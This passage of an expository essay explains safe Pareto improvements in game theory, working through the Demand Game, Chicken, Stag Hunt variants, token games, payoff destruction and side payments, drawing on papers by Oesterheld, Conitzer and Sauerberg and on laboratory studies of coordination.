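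This argument requires both players to follow the same isomorphism. Suppose two people get 1 each if they pick the same one of two identical doors and 0 otherwise, and the friend adds 0.5 to every payoff. If one player keeps the doors as they are while the other swaps them, players who would have picked the same door and got 1 each now pick different doors and get 0.5 each. In 2025, Oesterheld and Conitzer restated the assumption in a form that allows each player to use a different isomorphism. That form is too weak to prove that the bonus is safe in the door game, whereas the 2021 form proves it. Both forms work for Chicken, because there is only one isomorphism between any two versions of it.

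The restriction to reduced games prevents the two assumptions from contradicting each other. Without it, they would conflict in two versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors where each player can also resign, a strictly dominated action. In the first version, a player who resigns gives the opponent $10 if the opponent played Rock. In the second, the opponent must have played Paper to get the $10. The only isomorphism from the first full game to the second turns Rock into Paper, so the isomorphism assumption would imply that someone who plays Rock in the first plays Paper in the second. But by the elimination assumption, players treat both versions as ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, so someone who plays Rock in one also plays Rock in the other.

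### The book of games

Even with these restrictions, one might wonder whether any representatives could satisfy both assumptions in every game. Oesterheld and Conitzer sketch an argument that some could. Alice and Bob each own a book with a reduced game on every page. The books cover the same games, with numbered actions, and contain exactly one copy of each type. No two pages show isomorphic games, but every reduced game is isomorphic to one in the book. (The book therefore needs infinitely many pages, unless we limit the games that can arise.) On each page, Alice's book recommends an action to her and Bob's recommends one to him. To play a game, each of them

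1. removes strictly dominated actions until none are left,
2. finds the page with the isomorphic game,
3. matches the actions to the numbers on the page, using a fixed rule that both share if there are several ways to do it, and
4. plays the recommended action.

The elimination assumption holds here because Alice and Bob arrive at the same reduced game and the same page whether or not a dominated action is removed in advance.

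The isomorphism assumption holds because two isomorphic reduced games lead to the same page. If f matches the actions of Γ to the numbers on the page and g does this for Γ′, then

Π(Γ′) = g⁻¹(f(Π(Γ))),

and g⁻¹ ∘ f is an isomorphism from Γ to Γ′. For example, suppose the page for Chicken gives the number 1 to the aggressive action, and both books recommend 1. Alice and Bob then both demand in Chicken, and both press in the renamed version with Press and Yield.

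So the assumptions are consistent, but they don't make the representatives good at the game. With these two books, Alice and Bob would end up at war every time. The argument also doesn't show whether people behave as if they had such books. Someone who writes a program to play for them could build the procedure into it, at least for a limited set of games, but would have to accept a human representative's way of playing more or less as it is.

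### Labels and context

People often use information that a payoff table leaves out. Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of focal points in 1960 to describe how a shared clue can help people coordinate. Suppose an old map shows the desert as part of Aliceland. Alice and Bob might both take this as a sign that Alice will demand and Bob will refrain, even though the map doesn't change the payoffs.

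Now suppose the friend offers them Chicken with 1 added to every payoff, but played over a different desert, which the map shows as part of Bobbesia. If Alice and Bob follow the map again, Bob wins. Aliceland gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get in the original game, even though the games are isomorphic.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters should count as additional information about the game. The isomorphism assumption then either doesn't apply, or applies only if the context is translated along with the actions. They don't work out how to translate it, and instead assume that no relevant context exists. This makes the assumption easier to defend but narrower, and the players have to check whether it covers their case. In the Demand Game, the desert and the map stay the same, which makes the assumption more plausible. But if Bob would have yielded because Aliceland's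 army looked more frightening on parade, he no longer has that reason to yield once the armies are gone.

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested how well labels help people coordinate when they cannot talk to each other. In one game, they asked participants to imagine that they and a University of Chicago student would each choose a Chicago skyscraper to go to. When the payoffs were equal, players often coordinated on salient labels. But even a tiny difference between the players' payoffs made the labels much less effective, and many players failed to coordinate.

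The result for equal payoffs is a problem for anyone who applies the isomorphism assumption to payoffs alone. If two players meet because one building is famous, they may miss each other in a copy of the game with uninformative labels, even though every isomorphism between the two games maps meetings to meetings. The result for unequal payoffs is more reassuring. Labels seem to have less influence when the players disagree about which equilibrium is best, and safe Pareto improvements are meant mainly for such games.

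However, the experiment also shows that even a small change in payoffs can affect play. A game in which both players are indifferent between the meeting places is not isomorphic to one in which each slightly prefers a different place, so the isomorphism assumption implies nothing about how play in the two games compares. If a friend knows the payoffs only roughly, two games that look isomorphic might not be, and a small error could matter a great deal.

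### What happens when the stakes rise?

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number gives an isomorphic game, so the closest thing to a direct test of the isomorphism assumption is an experiment that changes only the stakes. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran such an experiment using coordination games whose actions had labels. In symmetric games, players coordinated on the salient label more often when the stakes were higher. In asymmetric games, where the players preferred different equilibria, coordination rates did not vary with the stakes and stayed close to the rate in the mixed equilibrium.

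The symmetric games are evidence against the assumption, and the usual excuse that money is not the same as utility doesn't help much here. If a player gets one amount for meeting and nothing for missing, there are only two payoffs to match. The $10 game is then isomorphic to the $100 game even for someone who values the last dollar much less than the first, as long as the players care only about their own winnings. Higher stakes could still benefit the players even if they play the two games differently, because a pair who would have missed each other and now meet are better off.

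The asymmetric games resemble Chicken more closely, and their coordination rates are steady, as the assumption predicts. But similar rates don't prove the assumption, because we can't tell from them what the same pair would have done at other stakes.

### Can an action nobody takes affect the outcome?

Oesterheld and Conitzer write that game theorists have rarely questioned the removal of strictly dominated actions, but economists had tested it in the laboratory. In *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (1987), Ross, Cooper and colleagues had people play symmetric, simultaneous-move games with several equilibria, one of which was better for everyone than the others. The players usually reached an equilibrium, though not always the best one, and which one they reached could depend on the payoffs attached to a dominated action. In the final article of the same title (1990), the economists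 rejected the hypothesis that dominated strategies are irrelevant.

Ross and colleagues explained this by supposing that players at first think their opponent might be cooperative, even if the cooperative action is dominated. To see how such a suspicion could work, add a third action, Help, to the Stag Hunt. The table gives one player's own payoffs, and the game is symmetric:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare | Other helps |
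|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 | 3 or 12 |
| Hare | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Help | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Hare strictly dominates Help, so the reduced game is the ordinary Stag Hunt whether the last number in the top row is 3 or 12. But suppose a player thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will help. Let p be the probability that the other hunts stag if they don't help. If the number is 3, hunting stag is better only when p is above 2/3, as in the ordinary Stag Hunt. If the number is 12, hunting stag is better when

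0.9 × 4p + 0.1 × 12 > 0.9 × (2 + p) + 0.1 × 3,

which means p above 1/3. A player who thinks p is 1/2 will hunt hare in one version and stag in the other, because of an action that neither player may ever take.

This mechanism does not operate in the Demand Game. Against an unarmed country, an armed country gets 5 whether it demands or refrains, so suspecting that Bobbesia might stay unarmed gives Alice no reason to favour either armed action. The same is true of the Complicated Temptation Game, where stealing on either project earns Player 1 6 if access is free, and controlling access on either project earns Player 2 nothing if Robot 1 refrains from stealing. Before relying on the elimination assumption in other games, one can check whether suspecting that an opponent might play a dominated action would give a player reason to favour some surviving actions over others.

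Dominated actions could also matter by making a game harder to think about. Ho and Weigelt studied coordination games in which each equilibrium divides a fixed total payoff differently. In *Task complexity, equilibrium selection, and learning*, they found that measures of a game's complexity, including the number of available choices, can predict how people play. Strategically equivalent games can differ in complexity, so a long list of useless actions might affect human players even if it would not affect a perfect reasoner.

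### Commitments and repeated play

The elimination assumption also depends on the representatives playing the game once, without making further commitments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is strictly dominated. But if the representatives could sign a contract under which each cooperates only if the other does, they might well both cooperate.

Repeating the game can have the same effect. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 per round, mutual defection gives each player 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 3. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. If each round is followed by another with probability d, continuing to cooperate gives a player an expected total of 2/(1 − d), while defecting now gives 3 + d/(1 − d). Continuing to cooperate is at least as good when d is 1/2 or more.

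Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that Alice and Bob can neither commit further nor delegate again. If the two could negotiate their own disarmament treaty, the countries might stay unarmed by default, and the argument would fail because it maps only armed outcomes to unarmed ones. The assumption also limits the role of reputation. Player 2 in the Complicated Temptation Game may resist an unfair order for the sake of future dealings, but those dealings must not change how the robots play the present game.

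### Would Alice grow bolder?

Alice knows that a clash between unarmed leaders does the countries no harm, so she might demand the desert more readily than she would with an army behind her. But she has instructions to value a clash at −3, exactly as she would have valued war.

The reply works only if Alice fully adopts these payoffs. Suppose Alice and Bob both give some weight w to the real value of a clash, which is 1, and the rest to the pretended value. They then value it at −3 + 4w. In the mixed equilibrium, each demands with probability

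q = 1/(4 − 4w).

This is the original 1/4 when w = 0, but it rises to 1/2 when w = 1/2. If w is above 3/4, a clash is worth more to them than yielding, so demanding strictly dominates refraining. The new game is not isomorphic to the old one for any w above zero. Bobbesia might get 0 because Alice now demands, whereas by default both sides would have refrained and Bobbesia would have got 1.

How serious this is depends on who the representatives are. A commissioner who loves her country may care about its real payoffs whatever her contract pays her. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that showing that a representative follows substitute payoffs takes a lot of insight into how they decide. They consider this out of reach when the people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions themselves. They propose instead a token game, in which the players only make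 announcements but have committed to turning the results into real actions. The payoffs are the players' real ones, so nobody has to pretend that a harmless outcome is a disaster.

### When players choose at random

"With certainty" is easy to interpret if Alice and Bob have a definite plan for each game that the parliaments don't know, but harder if they randomise. In Chicken with the bonus, independent draws in the two games left someone worse off about 13% of the time. The problem is more serious in the Demand Game.

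Suppose Alice and Bob play the mixed equilibrium with independent draws by default and under the new instructions. By default, there is a 6/16 chance that exactly one country wins the desert. The same country then wins under the new instructions with probability only 3/16, and otherwise it gets less than before. There is also a 9/16 chance that both would have refrained by default. In that case, the new draw gives the desert to one country and nothing to the other with probability 6/16. The probability that some country does worse is therefore

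6/16 × 13/16 + 9/16 × 6/16 = 33/64,

or about 52%. The outcome-by-outcome guarantee fails more often than not, although the average payoffs still rise.

The ranking of averages survives for a general reason. Let p(a) be the probability of outcome a in the default game, and suppose that the matching outcome φ(a) has the same probability in the new game. If φ is Pareto-improving, then for every player i,

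Σ p(a) uᵢ(φ(a)) ≥ Σ p(a) uᵢ(a),

where the sums run over all outcomes a. Nobody needs to know p for this. Aliceland and Bobbesia can even disagree about it, as long as each expects the probabilities to carry over. Nor does the argument depend on comparing averages. Aliceland's chance of getting at least 0 rises from 15/16 to 1, its chance of getting at least 1 rises from 12/16 to 13/16, and its chance of getting 2 stays at 3/16. A very cautious parliament would approve the new instructions too. What it loses is the assurance that it will never end up with less than it would otherwise have had.

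The parliaments could restore that assurance by fixing the random draws in advance. Before learning which game they will play, Alice and Bob could each draw a number between 0 and 1, then demand if it is below 1/4. The same draws would then decide the outcome of either game. Oesterheld and Conitzer do something similar with their book, whose random choices are made when it is printed.

One could also treat each randomised strategy as a separate action, so that an outcome is a pair of probabilities and its payoffs are averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention this option in their 2025 article because outcome correspondences cannot otherwise express mixed strategies, but they find it cumbersome. In the Demand Game, "both demand with probability 1/4" would be a single outcome, worth 3/4 to each country by default and 1 under the new instructions. The guarantee would again hold with certainty,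 but only for average payoffs.

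## When does it give a verdict, and when is it silent?

A new game is a safe Pareto improvement on the old one if no player is worse off under the new outcome in any pair of old and new outcomes that the assumptions about play allow. Some comparisons pass this test without any assumptions, others pass only with one or both of the usual assumptions, and many fail even with both.

### How many assumptions does it take?

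Nobody gets more than 2 in Chicken. If the friend can give each player a sure 2 instead, that is a safe Pareto improvement however the players would have played, even carelessly. At least one player always gains, because no outcome of Chicken gives 2 to both. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a similar case in a footnote, where one outcome of a game is at least as good for every player as all the others. The players can then bind themselves to that outcome without assuming anything about the default.

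Enforcing cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a safe Pareto improvement only if we assume that players don't choose dominated actions. Enforced cooperation gives each player 2, but a player who defected alone in the original game would have got 3. The assumption rules out cooperation in the original game, which leaves only mutual defection, so enforcing cooperation gains each player 1.

This assumption can be enough for a verdict even when it leaves several outcomes possible. Suppose a mediator offers Aliceland and Bobbesia a sure 2 each in place of the Demand Game. Without assumptions, the offer isn't safe, because a country that invades a defenceless neighbour gets 5. Under this assumption, however, both countries arm, and the offer is safe because no outcome in which both are armed gives either of them more than 2.

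The disarmament contract needs both assumptions. The table shows in how many of the remaining pairs some player is worse off:

| Change | No assumptions | Dominated actions removed | Isomorphic games also played alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken to a sure 2 each | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma to enforced cooperation | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Demand Game to a sure 2 each | 8 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
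| Demand Game to the disarmament contract | 50 of 64 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 4 |

The contract is also the only one of these changes that might benefit nobody, because it raises the countries' payoffs only if they would otherwise have gone to war.

A doubt about one assumption therefore affects only the verdicts that rely on it. If people play isomorphic games differently because of labels or stakes, that weakens the case for the disarmament contract but not the case for enforced cooperation.

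### Adding an assumption

A further assumption can only rule out more pairs, so it can create a verdict but never remove one. (If the assumptions contradict each other, no pairs are left and every game counts as a safe improvement on every other. This is why it matters that the usual assumptions are consistent.)

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a small change to the Demand Game that requires a further assumption. Suppose Aliceland can demand the desert with an army in two ways, by marching along the north road or the south road. Against an armed Bobbesia, the choice of road doesn't affect either country's payoff. Aliceland now has three armed actions but only two unarmed ones to replace them with, and the usual assumptions are no longer enough to prove that any change of instructions is an improvement.

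We can fix this by assuming that representatives treat the two roads as one action. We can then delete one road and continue as before. Unlike a dominated action, the deleted road is one Alice might actually take, so the outcome correspondence maps both marches to the same unarmed demand.

The High and Low games that Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2025 are versions of the Stag Hunt, where choosing High corresponds to hunting the stag. They also require assuming that anyone who would have chosen High still does, and that the players reach a pure equilibrium.

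Here are the 16 pairs under the first assumption alone, with the old outcomes in the rows and the new ones in the columns:

| | Both High (9, 8) | Only 1 High (1, 3) | Only 2 High (4, 1) | Both Low (7, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both High (8, 8) | no loss | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Only 1 High (0, 4) | no loss | Player 2 loses | ruled out | ruled out |
| Only 2 High (4, 0) | no loss | ruled out | no loss | ruled out |
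| Both Low (7, 7) | no loss | both lose | both lose | no loss |

Three of the nine remaining pairs involve a loss. In two of them, only one player switches from Low to High, which can change the payoffs from 7 each to 1 and 3. In the third, neither player switches, but Player 2 still loses because the payoff for choosing Low against High falls from 4 to 3.

The second assumption leaves only the four corners of the table, and we have ruled out one of them. Nobody loses in the other three, so the new game is a safe Pareto improvement. The assumption about equilibria alone would not be enough, because the players might then go from 8 each to 7 each.

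Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves doubt the second assumption, and they say that it is even less plausible if the equilibrium must be pure. In the mixed equilibrium of the old game, each player chooses High with probability 7/11, so they choose differently about 46% of the time. A friend who thinks the players might choose differently has no reason to accept the verdict.

### A sure 1.5 against Chicken

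Suppose the friend can offer each player a sure 1.5 instead of a game of Chicken. This isn't a safe Pareto improvement, because a player who would have won the desert gets 1.5 instead of 2. Chicken isn't a safe improvement on the sure payment either, because the players might go to war, and the usual assumptions don't link the two options.

The friend also gets no verdict on any equal payment above −3 and below 2, even a sure loss of 2.9 each, which is barely better than war. If we also assume that the players reach a pure equilibrium, one always gets 2 and the other 0. Chicken is then a safe improvement on any equal payment of 0 or less, but payments between 0 and 2 remain unranked.

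Having no verdict is different from judging the options equally good. If the friend were indifferent between Chicken and a sure 1.5, then a sure 1.6 would have to be better than Chicken, because it is better than 1.5. But neither sure amount is ranked against Chicken.

Withholding a verdict on 1.5 can be reasonable, even though the two payments add up to 3 and no outcome of Chicken has a total above 2. Both players may prefer to play because each expects more than 1.5 from Chicken. To expect that much, a player must believe they will win with a probability above 1/2, and the two players can't both be right about that. The friend may also care about a player who really was going to win, and who would lose 0.5 by accepting the payment.

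### Outcomes that have to stay as they are

Some agreements benefit both players on average but are not safe, and no adjustment can make them safe without giving up some of the gain. Oesterheld and Conitzer show this with the following game:

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b | Player 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays a | −5, −5 | 4, 0 | 10, −100 |
| Player 1 plays b | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 10, −100 |
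| Player 1 plays c | −100, 10 | −100, 10 | 3, 3 |

Action c is strictly dominated for both players. The remaining game resembles Chicken, with a as the aggressive action. Suppose its two pure equilibria are equally likely, so that each player gets 4 half the time and 0 half the time, or 2 on average. A binding agreement to play c would give both players 3 for certain. But the player who would have got 4 loses 1, so the agreement isn't a safe Pareto improvement.

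If (4, 0) and (0, 4) are the only possible default outcomes, the players can gain nothing safely. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can get it from one outcome of the game, or on average from a lottery over several. No feasible pair other than (4, 0) gives Player 1 at least 4 and Player 2 at least 0, so a safe improvement has to leave (4, 0) unchanged. The same is true of (0, 4).

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove a stronger result. If (4, 0) and (0, 4) sometimes occur by default and have to stay in place, the players cannot average 3 each, even if those two equilibria are unlikely. This is because (3, 3) has a higher total than any other feasible pair, so the players can only average 3 each if they get (3, 3) every time.

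An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no feasible alternative makes one player better off without hurting another. A safe Pareto improvement cannot change the payoffs of any Pareto-optimal outcome that might occur by default. In the Demand Game, all three peaceful outcomes with armies are Pareto-optimal because their payoffs add up to 2, the highest total available, so the disarmament contract changes the countries' payoffs only in the case of war.

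Sauerberg and Oesterheld use the same fact to show that having the representatives play for the players' real payoffs is restrictive. The new payoffs must then equal the old ones times a multiplier plus a constant. In Chicken, Player 1's payoffs of 2 and 0 both belong to Pareto-optimal outcomes and cannot change. Only a multiplier of 1 and a constant of 0 leave both payoffs unchanged, so war would still be worth −3. The disarmament contract avoids this because only the payoffs in Alice's and Bob's instructions have to match the original game.

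### Which average gains are safe?

The disarmament contract can use only actions that the countries already have. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider players who can replace each default outcome with any feasible pair of payoffs. The players' representatives announce actions in a token game as if they were playing the default game, and the players then carry out the agreed replacement. For example, whenever Alice and Bob both announce a demand, the countries could toss a coin for the desert.

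Replacing outcomes works only if the replacement preserves what made the original outcomes valuable. In the story behind Chicken, drivers win admiration by accepting a grave risk. They might win none if everyone knew that a coin toss would replace any collision.

With this freedom, the players never need more than one replacement for each default outcome. Under any safe improvement of this kind, both players get at least what outcome a gives them whenever the default would have been a, so their average payoffs across those cases are also at least as high. A lottery can produce these averages, so the players can replace a with that lottery and expect the same payoffs overall.

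For two players, Oesterheld and Conitzer give conditions under which an improvement on the players' average payoffs can be had safely. Draw a graph with Player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and Player 2's on the vertical axis. The feasible pairs form a polygon with no dents. The Pareto-optimal pairs lie along its upper right edge, which is called the frontier. Mark the outcomes that might occur by default, then draw two lines:

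- The upper line: go straight up to the frontier from the marked outcomes that are furthest left and furthest right, and join the two points you reach.
- The right-hand line: go straight right to the frontier from the highest and lowest marked outcomes, and join the two points you reach.

(The frontier has to extend far enough for these four points to exist.)

Moving an outcome straight up makes Player 2 better off and leaves Player 1's payoff unchanged. The frontier is never below the upper line, so if the players move every default outcome straight up to the frontier, their average payoffs end up on or above that line. Similarly, moving every default outcome right to the frontier makes Player 1 better off, leaves Player 2's payoff unchanged, and puts the average payoffs on or to the right of the right-hand line.

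The theorem distinguishes two cases. In the first, some feasible pair is at least as good for both players as every marked outcome. Part of the frontier between the two lines then consists of such pairs, and the players could safely replace all the default outcomes with any one of them. They can safely achieve an average improvement if at least one point on either line or on this part of the frontier is at least as good for both players.

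If no feasible pair is that good, the condition is stricter. Each line must contain a point that is at least as good as the improvement for both players.

In the more favourable case, two players can divide 6 in any way they like by binding agreement. By default they get 2 and 0 or 0 and 2, with equal probability, so each averages 1. Both would do better with 3 each than with either default outcome. The upper line runs along the frontier from (0, 6) to (2, 4), the right-hand line runs from (4, 2) to (6, 0), and the stretch between them covers the rest. The players can therefore safely achieve, on average, any division of the 6 that gives each at least 1. For example, to average 1 and 5, they replace (2, 0) with (2, 4) and (0, 2) with (0, 6).

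The game with action c belongs to the other case, since no feasible pair gives each player at least 4, as it must to be at least as good for both players as (4, 0) and (0, 4). Suppose (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1) are equally likely and the players never clash. Each player then averages 5/3. The two lines coincide and run from (0, 4) to (4, 0), so the theorem covers every average improvement with a total of at most 4. For example, replacing (1, 1) with (2, 2) raises each player's average to 2. The agreement to play c has a total of 6, which is well beyond the lines.

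These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the players replace (1, 1) with (3, 3) instead, they average 7/3 each. This replacement is safe even though the average lies beyond both lines. The theorem doesn't show that it is safe because it uses only the range of possible default outcomes and the players' average payoffs, not the probability of each outcome. The players need those probabilities to choose replacements that produce a particular average, but not to check that a given set of replacements is safe.

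### What does safety cost?

In the Demand Game, requiring an agreement to be safe doesn't reduce the total gain. If war has probability w, replacing it with a peaceful outcome raises the two countries' combined average payoff by 8w, and no unsafe agreement can raise it by more.

But safety limits how they can share the gain. If Aliceland gets the desert instead of war, it gains 5w on average and Bobbesia gains 3w, and no safe agreement that captures the whole gain can be more lopsided than this. An unsafe treaty could be. For example, when the default is the mixed equilibrium, a lottery between peaceful outcomes could leave Aliceland at its default average of 3/4 and raise Bobbesia's to 5/4. Oesterheld and Conitzer's claim that every average improvement on the Chicken part of the Demand Game is equivalent to a safe one is therefore too strong.

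In the game with action c, safety reduces the total as well. Suppose each player has the same probability p of being the one who gets 4. The best equal agreement is to play c, for 3 each. The best equal agreement that is also safe replaces every other default outcome with (3, 3) but leaves (4, 0) and (0, 4) in place, so each player averages

4p + 0p + 3(1 − 2p) = 3 − 2p.

The safe agreement therefore gives each player 2p less than the unsafe one. In the mixed equilibrium, p is 15/64. The default is then worth 5/8 to each player, the safe agreement about 2.53 and the unsafe one 3, so the players can get about 80% of the possible gain safely. If the default always ends in one of the two pure equilibria, p is 1/2 and they can get none of the gain safely. The players thus give up the least for safety when they would often have clashed or both held back, and the most when one of them would usually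 have won outright.

This calculation assumes that the players could have agreed on the unsafe option. If each believes they have a 0.8 chance of getting 4 and a 0.2 chance of getting 0, each expects 3.2 from the default and refuses a sure 3. They lose nothing by insisting on safety, because they would have refused the better agreement anyway. Players do lose something by insisting on safety if they share roughly the same expectations, or if an outsider who knows the odds can choose for them.

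Payments between players can recover some of the payoff lost by requiring safety. The outcome (4, 0) has to stay fixed only because the players have nothing better to replace it with. In their paper on expanding the applicability of safe Pareto improvements, Sauerberg and Oesterheld treat payoffs as transferable and let players pay each other. Both could then play c, for a total of 6, and Player 2 could pay 2 units to Player 1, which gives them 5 and 1 instead of 4 and 0. With similar arrangements for the other outcomes, they can add exactly 1 to every payoff of the default game. The new game is isomorphic to the old one, so nobody needs pretended payoffs. If the two pure equilibria are equally likely, each player now averages 3, the same as under the unsafe agreement.

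However, keeping the games isomorphic can be wasteful. After a clash, the players would have to leave themselves with −4 each, even though they could play c and get 3 each. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling the wasted payoff to an outside bettor before the game. The players commit to play c whatever they announce. They also commit to pay each other so that each ends up with the default payoff for the announced outcome, and to give the bettor the rest of their combined 6. The bettor receives 2 if exactly one player announces a, 4 if both announce b, and 16 if both announce a.

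A bettor who expects the mixed equilibrium values this contract at 4.75. If the bettor pays that much and the players share it equally, each gets an extra 2.375 in every outcome. This is safe for the players, and it raises each player's average from 0.625 to 3 if the bettor is right about the odds. The price must not affect how the players play, so they make no other commitments before the sale and don't learn the price until the game is over. The arrangement is not safe for the bettor, who has to estimate the probabilities and will lose money if the players clash less often than expected.

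## How often does a safe improvement exist, and how hard is it to find?

Whether a safe Pareto improvement exists depends on what the players can bind themselves to. An outside bettor can help them in almost any game, but the disarmament contract works only because Aliceland and Bobbesia have unarmed actions that can replace their armed ones. One small game is enough to compare most kinds of commitment.

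Sauerberg and Oesterheld call it Chicken with Concede:

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Swerving strictly dominates conceding for Player 2, so the reduced game is Chicken without the last column. In its mixed equilibrium, each player dares with probability 1/6 and gets 8/3 on average. Conceding would produce the highest total payoff, 8, but Player 1 would get all of it.

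### Working with the actions they have

When players can rewrite their representatives' instructions, as the parliaments in the Demand Game can, only the real payoffs limit which changes are safe. Each player picks a different replacement for each of their actions in the reduced game, and the change is safe if every new outcome is at least as good for both players as the one it replaces.

Each country in the Demand Game can replace its two armed actions in 12 ways, which makes 144 combinations. Only two of these, the default itself and the disarmament contract, leave neither country worse off in any outcome.

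In Chicken with Concede, the only safe improvement is the default itself. The outcome (5, 1) can only be replaced by itself, because no other outcome gives Player 1 at least 5 and Player 2 at least 1. The same is true of (1, 5), with the players' roles swapped. Keeping these two outcomes fixes all four actions, so the clash can't be replaced either.

Players who can't prove that a representative follows pretended payoffs may still be able to give up some actions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld restrict themselves to commitments that others can check afterwards by observing what the players did. In their example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice is a contract lawyer and can hide loopholes in the fine print. Bob can insist on a simple contract, which limits the damage but also makes the deal less flexible. By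 default they do both, which leaves this game:

| | Bob: low | Bob: medium | Bob: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: low | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 6 |
| Alice: medium | 4, 3 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Alice: high | 6, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob no longer needs a simple contract, and every payoff in the table rises by 1. (With the published payoffs, Bob is actually indifferent between simple and complicated contracts once the loopholes are gone. The argument needs simplicity to cost him at least a little, as it does in the story.)

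Giving up actions is a special case of rewriting instructions, so it doesn't help in Chicken with Concede either.

### Token games

In a token game, the players commit in advance to carry out an outcome of the original game, or a lottery over outcomes, for each combination of announcements they could make. They can write their announcements on paper, turn the papers over together and use a public coin toss for any lottery.

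Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with two countries that both want a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, either by using its navy or by making an announcement. Once dominated strategies are removed, each country claims only the disputed part. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If one uses its navy and the other makes an announcement, they get 5 and 0 respectively. If both use their navies, each gets −10.

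If both countries claimed the whole seaway, a navy against an announcement would give 8 and −1. That total of 7 is higher than any total in the reduced game, and the token game uses it to turn every default payoff v into 0.6v + 2:

- 5 and 0 become 5 and 2, through a lottery with a 2/3 chance of (8, −1) and a 1/3 chance of (−1, 8).
- 2 each becomes 3.2 each, through a 0.2 chance of (2, 2) and a 0.4 chance each of (8, −1) and (−1, 8).
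- −10 each becomes −4 each, through an even chance of (2, 2) and (−10, −10).

No single agreement could have satisfied two countries that both expected 5, since the most it can give both of them is 3.5.

Because the players pursue their real payoffs, a token game based on an isomorphism has to change each player's payoffs by a rule of the form mv + b, with m above zero. The payoffs of Pareto-optimal outcomes have to stay the same, so they are fixed points of the rule, which leaves little room:

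- With two different fixed points, nothing changes for that player.
- With one fixed point and m below 1, payoffs below the fixed point rise and those above it fall. With m above 1, the reverse happens. Some payoff therefore falls unless the fixed point is the player's highest or lowest payoff in the reduced game.

A two-player game therefore has no improvement of this kind if it has two Pareto-optimal outcomes with different payoffs. The Demand Game has no such improvement, although it does have the disarmament contract, so the ability to play a token game is not simply stronger than the ability to rewrite instructions.

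In Chicken with Concede, only (1, 5) is Pareto-optimal in the reduced game. Player 1's payoff of 1 lies between −9 and 5, so none of Player 1's payoffs can change. Player 2 gets their highest payoff there, so their other payoffs could move closer to 5. But then the clash would have to be replaced with a lottery that gives Player 1 exactly −9 and Player 2 more than −9. No lottery does this, because Player 1 gets −9 only when a clash is certain, and then Player 2 gets −9 too.

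The restriction disappears if all players can credibly reveal their default actions, since they can then replace each default outcome separately. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a safe Pareto improvement exists in this case exactly when at least one outcome of the reduced game is not Pareto-optimal. In Chicken with Concede, for example, the players could replace the clash with an even lottery between (1, 5) and (8, 0) without changing any other outcome. The lottery gives them 4.5 and 2.5 on average.

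### Destroying payoff

In their paper on expanding the applicability of safe Pareto improvements, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let players in a token game also commit to destroy some of their own payoff. This is enough to produce an improvement in Chicken with Concede.

Player 1's payoffs stay the same, and each of Player 2's payoffs moves 2/7 of the way towards 5, so −9 becomes −5, 1 becomes 15/7 and 3 becomes 25/7. Lotteries between (1, 5) and (8, 0) produce the new peaceful outcomes. If both players announce that they dare, a lottery between clashing and swerving gives them −5 each, and Player 1 then destroys 4 of its payoff to return to −9. If Player 1 kept the 4, a clash would be less bad for it than in the original game, and the players might not play the new game as they would the original.

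For two players, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a token game with destroyed payoff can improve on the default through an isomorphism in exactly two cases:

- No outcome of the reduced game is Pareto-optimal.
- The reduced game has exactly one Pareto-optimal pair of payoffs, this pair includes at least one player's highest payoff in the reduced game, and that player has some other payoff there too.

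In the case without Pareto-optimal outcomes, each player's payoffs can move a small fraction of the way towards the highest payoff that player could get anywhere in the original game. In the other case, one player is already at their highest payoff. That player's other payoffs can move a small fraction of the way towards it, while the other player's payoffs stay the same. Both changes are possible because the players can overshoot the other player's target payoff and destroy the excess, rather than having to hit it exactly.

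Therefore, if a two-player game has no improvement through an ordinary token game, destroying payoff can help at most one player.

### Paying each other and selling contracts

If the players can also pay each other, both can gain in Chicken with Concede. Sauerberg and Oesterheld turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5:

| Announcements | Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
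| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve with probability 7/12 |
| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 4 |

In the top row, each player expects 5/12 × (−9) + 7/12 × 3 = −2. In the other rows, conceding gives payoffs of 8 and 0, and the payment divides the 8 as required.

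We can derive the multiplier m and the constant b from two limits. Each peaceful outcome of the default has a total payoff of 6, and the new total can't exceed 8, so 6m + 2b ≤ 8. A player who would have won must still get at least 5, so 5m + b ≥ 5. The smallest m that satisfies both is 0.5, with b = 2.5. This choice does well on average because a smaller multiplier makes the clash less harmful.

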